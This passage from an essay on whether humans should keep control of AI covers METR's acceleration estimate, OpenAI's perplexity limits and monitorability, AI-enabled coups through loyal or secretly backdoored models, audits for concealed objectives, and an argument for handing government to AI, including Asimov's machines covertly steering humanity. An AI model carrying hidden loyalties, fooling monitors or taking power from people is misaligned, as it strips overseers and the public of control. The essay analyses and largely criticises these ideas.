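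If Aguirre is right, Dafoe's mechanism works differently for superintelligence. Competition spreads a technology when it benefits those who adopt it, but a government that won the race to superintelligence would lose control of its country along with everybody else. Governments that understood this would have the same kind of reason to agree on a ban as they had with germ weapons, which can kill the side that releases them. But AI may keep giving its owners an advantage until they lose control, and nobody knows at what point that would happen, so a government that accepted Aguirre's argument could still want to develop AI almost to that point.

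His boundary would also be hard to enforce. A chatbot is general and fairly intelligent, but it becomes far more autonomous when somebody writes a short program that lets it plan, use a computer and keep working. A cap on computation gets weaker as researchers find ways to do more with the same amount.

### How fast AI is improving in 2026

Wang's essay of 22 November is notable because Meta is itself trying to build superintelligence. He wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that he expected nearly every field to advance too fast for people to understand or monitor. He also complained that the industry lazily treats superintelligence as inevitable and safety as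 the only problem left.

Wang therefore accepts much of Sutton's reasoning but rejects his conclusion. He thinks the scientific problems of making AI more capable are probably solved, leaving specialist know-how, plumbing and experiments. His clearest example was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that a mathematician at Anthropic said he had found with Claude two days earlier. Free Press Journal reported that the proof had passed several computer checks, while Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* still called the claim unverified. Wang urged the whole industry to leave its "default path" but didn't say whether Meta was on it.

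His argument about control depends on speed, which METR has tried to measure at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

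Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work.

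METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, which makes it less likely that capping computation alone would limit AI. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*,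 was more sceptical. He pointed to METR's close ties with the industry and to Anthropic's approaching share offering, which a story about self-improving AI could help. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work.

A one-time doubling of the rate of progress would be easier to adapt to than a doubling every year. If Anthropic stayed at twice the old rate, it would make six years' worth of progress in three years, but if the rate doubled again each year, it would make fourteen (2 + 4 + 8). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation in which acceleration compounds implies superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had no part in this report and hadn't seen the unredacted version. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks in the next twelve months, though it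 had changed its mind about them several times and wasn't confident. Even with a one-time doubling, a law that takes two years to pass would arrive after four years' worth of progress at the old rate.

Companies can still stop, at least briefly. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, connects OpenAI's pause in September to a series of security incidents. In one of them, an AI agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. For its new frontier models, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, by six weeks. It said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents.

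These pauses are hard to reconcile with strong determinism but fit the weak version well. Each company stopped for a limited time, and OpenAI has complained that it had to decide without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. It wants a common rule so that companies don't lose their position by being cautious.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI asked other leading developers to join its commitment never to give up human control in exchange for superintelligence. OpenAI proposed one standard for safeguards before each capability threshold and another for adjustable limits on how far AI exceeds people. Both standards need a shared way to measure capability.

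The measurement comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by their perplexity on text the models haven't seen. A model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the $i$-th actual token the probability $p_i$, then over $N$ tokens

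$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

and perplexity is $e$ raised to that power. For example, if a model gave the two tokens of a very short text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its log-perplexity would be about 1.39 and its perplexity 4. On average it was as unsure as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's scores. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct next token.

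| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | New capabilities, of an unknown kind |

A model that can hold a conversation and one that solves open problems in mathematics score only ten percentage points apart. Pachocki stressed that it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. This makes it difficult to set a threshold just below a danger, because nobody knows at what score the danger starts. He also warned that AI-driven research could bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027.

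OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to be monitorability, meaning whether developers can reliably tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects the main auditing methods to work less well as models improve, and models to get even better at recognising tests. He proposed that developers stay below a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitoring written reasoning.

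Monitorability is a sensible place to start, since people need to see what a system is doing to correct it. But a company could monitor a system perfectly and still depend on it too much to switch it off. Monitorability is also a test of the developer's tools and doesn't settle how much smarter than people AI should become, which OpenAI says society should decide. In Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman calls this "a very deep question" and expects it to become pressing soon, once monitorability and alignment no longer limit progress. Neither he nor Brockman has proposed a way for society to answer it.

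Perplexity doesn't help much here either, because it doesn't measure intelligence relative to people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. AI overtook people on this measure years ago, and people remained in control.

Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum of $-\ln p_i$ over its tokens is 90 for both. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, they score 0.90 and 0.69, and the second score would fall inside Pachocki's warning window. Researchers at OpenAI replied that they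 weren't making a specific proposal and that this is easy to adjust for, and it does seem fixable. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested measuring per byte of text, and reported a score of 0.819 for a Microsoft model that uses OpenAI's tokens and so can be compared directly.

Progress after pretraining is much harder to deal with. Pachocki himself listed this among the metric's weaknesses, along with the fact that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, according to Mint's *Explained*. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A cap on perplexity would have had little effect on most of what OpenAI achieved in between.

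Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, he estimated that models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading companies, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially since companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. So the proposal, as far as it relies on perplexity, would slow AI down without limiting how smart it becomes.

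Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought developers could also game the measure by raising a model's perplexity while barely reducing the capabilities they care about. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures would be easier to game. Stein-Perlman's more serious objection was that researchers would keep finding better methods while staying below the limit, so whoever eventually crossed it, or stole the methods, could advance very suddenly. He preferred caps on computing power or compulsory delays before deployment, and he doubted that anyone would soon know how to get strong evidence that it was safe to resume.

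Ajeya Cotra supported publishing the scores and called perplexity a natural thing to track and set limits on. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, called OpenAI's statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His comment is too harsh on the idea of requiring safeguards before each threshold, but it raises a fair worry about limits that the companies can revise. The parties to the Montreal Protocol mostly tightened their limits as evidence came in, whereas OpenAI's would loosen as confidence grew. The developers waiting to proceed would also be the people best placed to declare themselves confident.

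Pachocki asked the industry to agree on a first limit but didn't set one himself. OpenAI's scores come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom. OpenAI also left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. A company that refused to join could carry on while its rivals waited. Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol lost access to trade in CFCs. The nearest equivalent for AI would be cutting off a company's supply of advanced chips, which OpenAI can't do without governments.

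## Which people hold the control now

A government that could cut off any company's chips would have a great deal of power over AI, so it matters who controls the government. Asking whether humans should "remain" in control assumes that humans are in control today. Some are, but a citizen of a one-party state may have little say in how the country is governed, and a worker may have little say when an employer closes the town's only factory.

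The word also affects what the premise would protect. If a small group makes most of the decisions now, a rule that kept every decision with the people who make it now would keep that group from losing control to AI, but also to other people.

### States and corporations as artificial agents

The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that people gave up much of their control to modern states and corporations long before AI. He counts these as artificial agents, which people have been building since the seventeenth century to do what no individual could. Their actions are hard to explain by the thoughts of their members. They also spread rather like machines, because the same design works with very different people. Denmark and South Korea, for example, have little else in common, but both are prosperous modern states. Runciman calls this earlier transformation,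 which brought economic growth and much longer lives, the "First Singularity", after "the Singularity", futurists' term for a coming transformation by AI.

If Runciman is right, people have already largely given away the control that, on this premise, they should keep. But people can still correct these agents, if slowly. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933, after the public had turned against it. Runciman's account fits relations between states better, since no single electorate could rid the world of nuclear weapons.

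AI would differ from these older agents partly in speed. Newspapers, courts and protest movements can roughly keep up with a ministry because they are all made up of people. The difference in speed is only one of degree, though, and financial markets already move faster than their regulators.

A company run by AI could carry on without human members, which makes it different in kind from existing companies. If everyone at BP resigned tomorrow, its contracts and oil platforms would remain, but nobody would be there to run them. Runciman writes that states and corporations have never entirely escaped their human make-up, but that thinking machines may change this, and that states, corporations and machines might then cooperate and leave people out.

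Runciman's comparison supports the premise more than it undermines it, because people have had trouble controlling even institutions that can't function without them. He doesn't recommend giving up, although a New Statesman reviewer thought his detached tone sounded like political quietism, and a reader could conclude from the book that the handover is already complete. According to TUM's *Digital Democracies Lecture Series hosts David Runciman* (2024), he wants societies to keep human judgement and to adapt their checks on governments and corporations to AI.

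### Whether governments follow the public

The best-known evidence that the public lacks control comes from the United States. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each of which asked whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. They estimated support among people on middle incomes and among the affluent, meaning people at the 90th income percentile. They also recorded which side powerful interest groups took, and whether the government made the change within four years. They then fitted a model of this form:

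$$\text{adoption} = a + b_1(\text{middle}) + b_2(\text{affluent}) + b_3(\text{groups})$$

Each $b$ measures how strongly one group's preferences predict adoption when the other two stay the same.

| Whose preferences | Estimate when considered alone | Estimate when considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

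A proposed policy's chance of adoption rose from about 18% to 45% when support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%. It stayed at around 30% when support among middle-income people rose by the same amount. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy, and get what they want mostly when the affluent want it too.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the affluent and the middle-income group agreed on 1,594 of 1,779 policies. In the other 185 cases, the affluent got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle 87 times (47%). The government adopted 37% of the changes that only the affluent favoured, compared with 26% of those that only the middle favoured. In 67 of its 87 wins, the middle had opposed a change that the government then did not adopt.

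These figures make it hard to argue that the middle generally loses. They don't refute Gilens and Page, though, because a group can win half its disagreements without having caused any of the outcomes.

Bashir (2015) tested the method on artificial data in which he had given middle-income citizens a little over half as much influence as the affluent. In more than a fifth of trials, an analysis like the original one estimated middle-income citizens' influence as essentially zero. The two groups' preferences are so similar (the raw correlation is 0.94) that the method can easily attribute one group's influence to the other.

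The newest criticism concerns Gilens's earlier work, in which he looked only at policies where support differed by more than ten percentage points between income groups. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this restriction produced Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists within each part of the data disappears when someone combines the parts. An invented example with four policies shows how:

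| Policy | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| A, which the affluent like more | 20% | 30% |
| B, which the affluent like more | 40% | 40% |
| C, which the poor like more | 60% | 25% |
| D, which the poor like more | 80% | 35% |

Within each pair, the policy with twenty points more support among the poor is ten points more likely to be adopted. But the best-fit line for all four policies is flat, which makes it look as if the government ignored the poor completely.

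Enns thinks the data can't settle which income group policymakers respond to. When he corrected for the paradox in simulated data where policy followed only the affluent, the poor still appeared to have influence, again because the groups want such similar things. He thinks the 2014 model can't settle the question either, because its results depend heavily on an uncertain correction for survey error.

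He did find that public opinion as a whole predicts policy about as well as interest groups' positions do. But public opinion correlates at 0.95 with the opinions of the affluent, so politicians could still be following the affluent.

None of this covers the very rich. The 90th percentile was a family income of about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns illustrates with two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the findings with Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026). Gelman doubted that they changed the political conclusion much, since it still seemed to him that "rich people rule". Enns replied that it matters whether ordinary people have some influence or none, because taking part is worthwhile only if they have some. They agreed that these surveys can't measure the influence of billionaires.

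The American public probably has some control over its government, though nobody has shown who holds how much of it. The word "remain" is therefore partly accurate for a democracy like the United States.

### Who controls a company

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means found that 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance had no owner with enough shares to control them. Managers ran these companies, and the thousands of small shareholders who legally owned them could do little except sell. At some technology companies, one person has control instead. Mark Zuckerberg has around 60% of the votes at Meta with well under a fifth of the shares, so the other owners can't outvote him. In both cases, most of the people the company affects have no vote.

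OpenAI's board ran into another limit on its control in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the company couldn't work without its staff. If AI had been doing most of the research, the board could have ignored the employees' threat, but a chief executive with sole access to the AI could also have refused to accept the dismissal.

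### How a few people could take control

Keeping AI under human control may mean keeping it under the control of very few humans. The economist Daron Acemoglu makes this objection in *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024), an article in the Oman Observer. He imagines the world a year before the invention of AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, when a "Corporation X" already controls systems nearly as capable. The company could use them to destroy democracy, or could damage it unintentionally while enriching shareholders. Safeguards that align the AI with its owner's aims wouldn't help, because the owner's aims are the problem. Acemoglu doesn't expect a rival company to restrain Corporation X, and thinks competition might make both more ruthless. He was sceptical that such advanced AI was on the way, but his argument doesn't depend on its arrival.

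*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways this could end in an outright seizure of power.

On the first, a head of state or a military commander replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader. A coup normally needs many people to obey. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got in and voted to lift it within about three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it credited citizens who had resisted and soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

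Suppose an order needs 1,000 soldiers, and one in five would refuse it. The leader faces about 200 refusals and doesn't know which soldiers will refuse. If 1,000 copies of one AI model receive the same order, they will probably all obey or all refuse. Training the model to refuse unlawful orders would help only as long as the leader couldn't have it retrained.

Hidden loyalties are the second route. Someone at an AI company builds a system that secretly serves them, and the system passes its tests, enters the armed forces or the civil service, and acts on that loyalty later. Researchers have built crude versions of the mechanism. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Unlike those researchers, a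 general who bought such a system would not know what had been hidden in it.

The third route is exclusive access. A few people in a company or a government have AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, breaking into computers, planning or persuasion, and they use it to gain power until nobody can stop them. This route doesn't require a robot army at the start, so it could become possible sooner than the other two. But the group needs a large lead and must keep others from catching up or finding out.

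Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, and the first two routes need armed forces or governments that depend on AI far more than they do now. But all three would work with AI that is perfectly aligned with the person giving the orders.

### Central control against dispersed power

Many proposals to keep AI under human control would give that control to fewer people. A government might license only a handful of developers, merge developers into one national project, or keep the most capable models secret so that criminals can't copy them. Each measure makes accidents and theft easier to prevent but also gives somebody the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

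Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, wants to prevent both the abuse of superintelligence and the accidental loss of control over it anywhere on the planet. He argues that even if researchers knew how to control superintelligence, the world would still lack political institutions to stop people from abusing it, and that no single person, company or government should be able to do so. Preventing accidental loss of control everywhere needs an authority that can reach every laboratory, but the risk of abuse is a reason to worry about giving anyone that much power.

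Which danger deserves more weight depends partly on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a single AI project has a 10% chance of falling to someone who uses it to seize power, and that five rival projects, which can watch and resist one another, reduce this to 1%. Every project also has its own chance of a disastrous accident. If all these chances are independent, the chance that at least one disaster happens is:

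| Chance of an accident per project | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 6% |
| 5% | 15% | 23% |

Spreading the technology out is better if it is safe, but a single project is better if it is dangerous, even though a single project is ten times as likely to end in a seizure of power. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the possibility that five competitors would hurry and each cause more accidents, which would strengthen the case for a single project. Acemoglu would also doubt that rivals restrain one another this much. But the table explains why people who agree about the premise can disagree sharply about whether to centralise AI.

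### Dividing control, auditing it and voting on it

Several bodies may be able to share control of a single project. For example, the developer, a regulator, a parliamentary committee, a court and a foreign inspectorate could share it. Four of the five would have to agree before the project trained a more capable system or changed whom the system obeys, but any one could pause the work for thirty days. Requiring more agreement to start than to stop makes sense because a pause is usually easier to undo. However, one body could pause the work repeatedly to extract favours, and the scheme fails if one party appoints all five.

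Control has to be divided at the top too. In the American nuclear forces, two officers must act together to launch a missile, but the president alone can order the launch. A company would have a similar gap if two engineers had to approve every change to its model but the chief executive could dismiss both.

Davidson and his co-authors also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's model had a hidden loyalty, whoever it served would then control only part of an army. This approach requires several capable developers, so it sacrifices some of the safety of having only one.

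Independent audits are the obvious protection against hidden loyalties, and some evidence suggests they can work. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data. A skilled insider would presumably hide a loyalty better than Anthropic hid this objective. Auditors also depend on the company for access, and the public may see little of what they find. Most of the best evidence in METR's report on Anthropic was redacted. So the law would have to guarantee auditors' access, and someone other than the developer would have to choose the auditors.

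Neither divided keys nor audits give the public a say in whether to build something. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, supports democratic oversight but complains that ordinary people have little say over which potentially dangerous AI products companies release. People who never use a chatbot can still be harmed by malware that others write with it.

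Marcus seems right, and the way American government works makes the problem worse. In the data on 1,779 policies, middle-income Americans won mainly by blocking changes, because new laws are hard to pass. A company doesn't need a new law to release a model, so the difficulty of passing laws protects the public from unwanted laws but makes unwanted products harder to stop. EconoTimes also notes that Microsoft held a nine-week public consultation on its AI guidelines. That is better than nothing, but a company can still ignore the answers.

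Voters can't sensibly decide on every AI product. A more workable rule would have elected legislatures decide on major transitions, such as training a system far beyond existing ones or putting AI in command of soldiers. Regulators who answer to the legislature could handle the rest, much as they approve drugs.

A vote to transfer power isn't enough if later voters can't reverse it. In March 1933, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. Intimidation and arrests had made the vote far from free, but even a fair vote would not have let later voters reverse the decision. The Act was due to expire after four years, but by then no independent parliament existed to refuse an extension. If a legislature approves a major transition, its approval would therefore need an expiry date, and the courts, soldiers and auditors enforcing that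 date would need to be independent of the new system.

### Humans, the public or accountable institutions

The premise could give the final say to "humans". This is the easiest wording to agree on, since it excludes only AI, and it covers the danger that people with very different politics share. But a dictator with an AI army would satisfy it. The Pro-Human AI Declaration has separate clauses on the concentration of power, which suggests that campaigners recognise the problem.

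Requiring that "the public" hold control would rule out a dictator but, taken literally, also judges and central bankers, whom many democracies deliberately shield from public opinion. It would be very hard to check whether a country complied, judging by the long argument over Gilens and Page's data.

The phrase "accountable institutions" comes closest to describing how people control anything large. An auditor can check whether a court can overrule a ministry, or whether shareholders can remove a director. But an institution can be accountable to the wrong people, as a secret police force may be strictly accountable to the ruling party. Existing institutions could also use the phrase to defend their own position, a problem it shares with the word "remain".

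The premise is probably best worded as "the final say should belong to institutions that the public can correct and replace". "Should belong" is better than "should remain" because the public may lack this power in some places and may not have enough of it anywhere. This wording still allows independent courts and central banks, as long as the public can change their mandates.

This wording is too long for a slogan, and it makes a claim about democracy as well as machines. Governments that don't answer to their own people would have good reason to refuse it, and some of them have advanced AI programmes. A treaty that needed their signatures might have to use the word "humans" instead, which would not stop them from using AI against their own citizens.

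## The argument that AI would govern better

Someone living under a government like that might prefer to be ruled by the AI. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that everyone should eventually want this, including people in well-run democracies. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. Forethought published it in June as a personal guest post and doesn't necessarily agree with him.

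Isaac Asimov imagined a similar outcome in his 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", in which computers called the Machines run the world economy and begin making small errors. The world's leader asks for an explanation and doesn't get one. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, works out that the Machines are making the errors on purpose to reduce the influence of their human opponents, and that they now steer humanity for its own good. The leader calls this horrible. She replies that it may be wonderful, because people can now avoid every conflict. Bentham's Bulldog uses this exchange as the epigraph to his essay about trustworthy AI, which is an odd choice because the Machines never told anyone what they were doing.

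### Virtue, competence and speed

Bentham's Bulldog gives three grounds for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI. The first is virtue, because developers can train AI for compassion and fairness with no obvious upper limit, whereas evolution didn't select people for these traits as such. He thinks current models are already nicer and more reflective than people. He suspects he would prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough to be president.

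The second is competence. He expects the coming decisions to be extremely hard, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting them on competition, or how to stop a small group from threatening a civilisation with some future weapon. The third is speed, because a threat could develop before any cabinet could meet to discuss it.

Competence seems the strongest of these, at least if AI becomes much better than people at predicting a policy's effects. Speed is the weakest, because people can let a system act within milliseconds and decide afterwards whether to keep using it. The evidence for virtue is also thinner than he suggests. Companies train their models to be pleasant in conversation, where a model has almost no power. This is weak evidence of how a model would govern, just as a politician's charm before taking office is.

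Even if all three grounds are sound, people could keep the final say and use AI as an adviser. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they would ignore its most important advice. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong still eat it, and he expects that humanity would likewise fail to act if an AI told it to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. He compares giving humans a veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top player.

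A beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves would make him play worse. But we know how good Carlsen is from his results, and winning doesn't give him the power to cancel the next tournament. A veto over a ruler mostly protects against the ruler turning out to be bad, and it can be worth having even if people sometimes use it foolishly.

### What he wants AI to do with power

He wants AI that thinks carefully about ethics and changes its priorities as a result, rather than simply carrying out today's values more efficiently. He wants this because he believes that every past society made terrible moral mistakes and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception.

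He sorts possible futures into three kinds. In an optimal world, somebody has worked out the right values and uses the universe's resources accordingly. In a compromise world, resources go toward a mixture of the values people would hold after ideal reflection. In an unguided world, nobody aims at anything in particular, much as now. He guesses that a compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than a tenth of the value of a compromise one. He expects continued human rule to produce an unguided world, which by his estimates would lose more than 99% of the value of an optimal one.

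The gaps are large partly because moral theories disagree about what to do with enormous resources. On one theory, only total wellbeing counts, so the best future might contain a vast number of barely happy people. On another, a new life adds value only if it is happy enough, so the same future could be worse than an empty universe. These are guesses, as he says, and they matter much less to someone who mainly wants good hospitals and fair courts than to someone who wants to maximise value across the galaxy.

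He sets six conditions that AI should meet before people hand over most critical decisions:

- Alignment: people have strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, either because it behaves well when it could misbehave or because researchers can read its motives from its inner workings.
- Philosophical aptitude: it wants to find moral truths, sometimes holds views that people don't, and changes its mind in response to evidence. Professional philosophers could judge whether it surpasses the best of them.
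- No lock-in: it isn't interested in making its present values permanent without a very good reason.
- Coherence: its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which isn't true of current models.
- Intelligence: it is immensely better at thinking than people are.
- Testing: it has done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company, and people have then spent some time making high-stakes decisions in consultation with it.

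These conditions are demanding, and the essay is about whether to hand government over to AI, not when. But Bentham's Bulldog also worries that measures to keep AI out of government now would make it less likely that a handover ever happens.

### Losing a say, and disliking the result

The obvious objection to a handover is that it would disenfranchise people. Bentham's Bulldog answers that an AI with better moral judgement would recognise if this were a serious wrong, and would let people keep their say. He also thinks human rule could exclude far more beings if digital minds become numerous and can't vote. He doubts that having a say matters much in itself. He points out that children can't vote, and that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments researchers develop.

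The comparisons with children and cancer research are weak. Children get the vote at eighteen, but adults under a permanent AI government would never get it. The public doesn't choose cancer treatments, but it elects the people who fund the research, and patients can refuse treatment.

His proposed compromise is better. People would keep the solar system and a big slice of other resources, while AI decided what to do with the rest of space, which few people have strong wishes about. This would preserve nearly everything the human-control premise covers, since all existing governments and corporations are on Earth. But the AI would become vastly more powerful than the people it had made the deal with, so they would stay independent only as long as it let them.

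The other objection is that a reflective AI might discover moral truths that people hate. An environmentalist, for example, may love forests without a general wish to do whatever turns out to be best. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human rule could also turn out very badly by the environmentalist's standards. He also argues that values will change greatly over long periods unless somebody locks in the present ones, so keeping people in charge wouldn't preserve today's values. If there are no moral truths to find, he wants the AI to pursue a reasonable compromise among human values.

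He also argues that if you would want what the AI recommends after thinking better and longer, you have a reason to want it now. In the same way, if you are about to drink something that you don't know is poisoned, you have a reason to stop, because you wouldn't drink it if you knew more. But the poison case is easy because a warning would only help you stay alive, which you already wanted. The AI might be telling you to want something different, so you would need a very good reason to believe that it was right.

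### Being right and being in charge

Even if an AI would govern better, it might have no right to govern. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from superior knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a dietician may know what you should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to control your diet.

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out the reasoning that Estlund attacks:

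1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and people should judge procedures by those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which outcomes these are.
3. If those people hold the power, decisions are more likely to be legitimate.
4. So decisions are more likely to be legitimate if an elite of knowers holds the power.

AI would make the second step much easier to accept, because people could compare its forecasts with their own. Estlund objects to the third step. He thinks whoever coerces people owes them a justification that every reasonable citizen could accept, and that reasonable citizens will disagree about who the experts are. Superintelligence wouldn't end that disagreement if people can't agree on what counts as good government.

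A fair vote for AI rule would answer much of this objection, because the AI's authority would then rest on people's choice as well as its own knowledge. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes AI's legitimacy as "entirely derivative", meaning that it comes from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on AI. On that view, voters can give an AI some legitimacy, but they would normally expect to be able to withdraw it. The minority who voted against the AI never agreed to give it any, and in an ordinary democracy they could at least expect another election.

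Philip Pettit's objection is harder to answer with a vote. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with you arbitrarily, whether or not they use it. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten but still lives at the master's discretion. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that, by this standard, a benevolent AI that nobody can overrule dominates everyone. A single vote doesn't help, because a master people voted for is still a master. Regular votes would help if people could use them to remove the AI.

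Rost doubts that they could use them well. People must recognise arbitrary interference to contest it, and a far more intelligent ruler might interfere in ways that nobody could identify. Rost assessed a superintelligent authority with limited powers on six dimensions, including accountability and the possibility of shutting it down, and found structural failures on four. Better institutional design might fix two of these, by keeping the authority within its remit and making the arrangement more resilient. Rost thinks the other two, domination and the inability to give citizens reasons they can follow, need new political theory. The safeguards would also tend to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the authority.

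Niko Kolodny bases the case for democracy on social equality. In "Rule Over None" (2014) he argued that people have a claim not to be one another's social inferiors, and that an equal opportunity to influence political decisions helps to satisfy it. This doesn't obviously count against AI rule. A farmer is at the mercy of the weather without being its inferior, and if an AI government were just a mechanism, its citizens might all be equals. But Bentham's Bulldog can't easily use this defence, because he wants rulers with great virtue and wisdom, and hopes they would have political rights too. Such rulers sound very much like superiors. Whoever could adjust the AI would also stand above everyone who couldn't. On Kolodny's account, citizens aren't the inferiors of an elected official, because they have an equal chance to influence who holds the office. A vote on AI rule would therefore have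 to be repeated to satisfy Kolodny too.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher himself objects to "algocracy", a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He argues that legitimate decision-making must let people participate and understand what is going on, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both. His objection doesn't require AI to be superintelligent.

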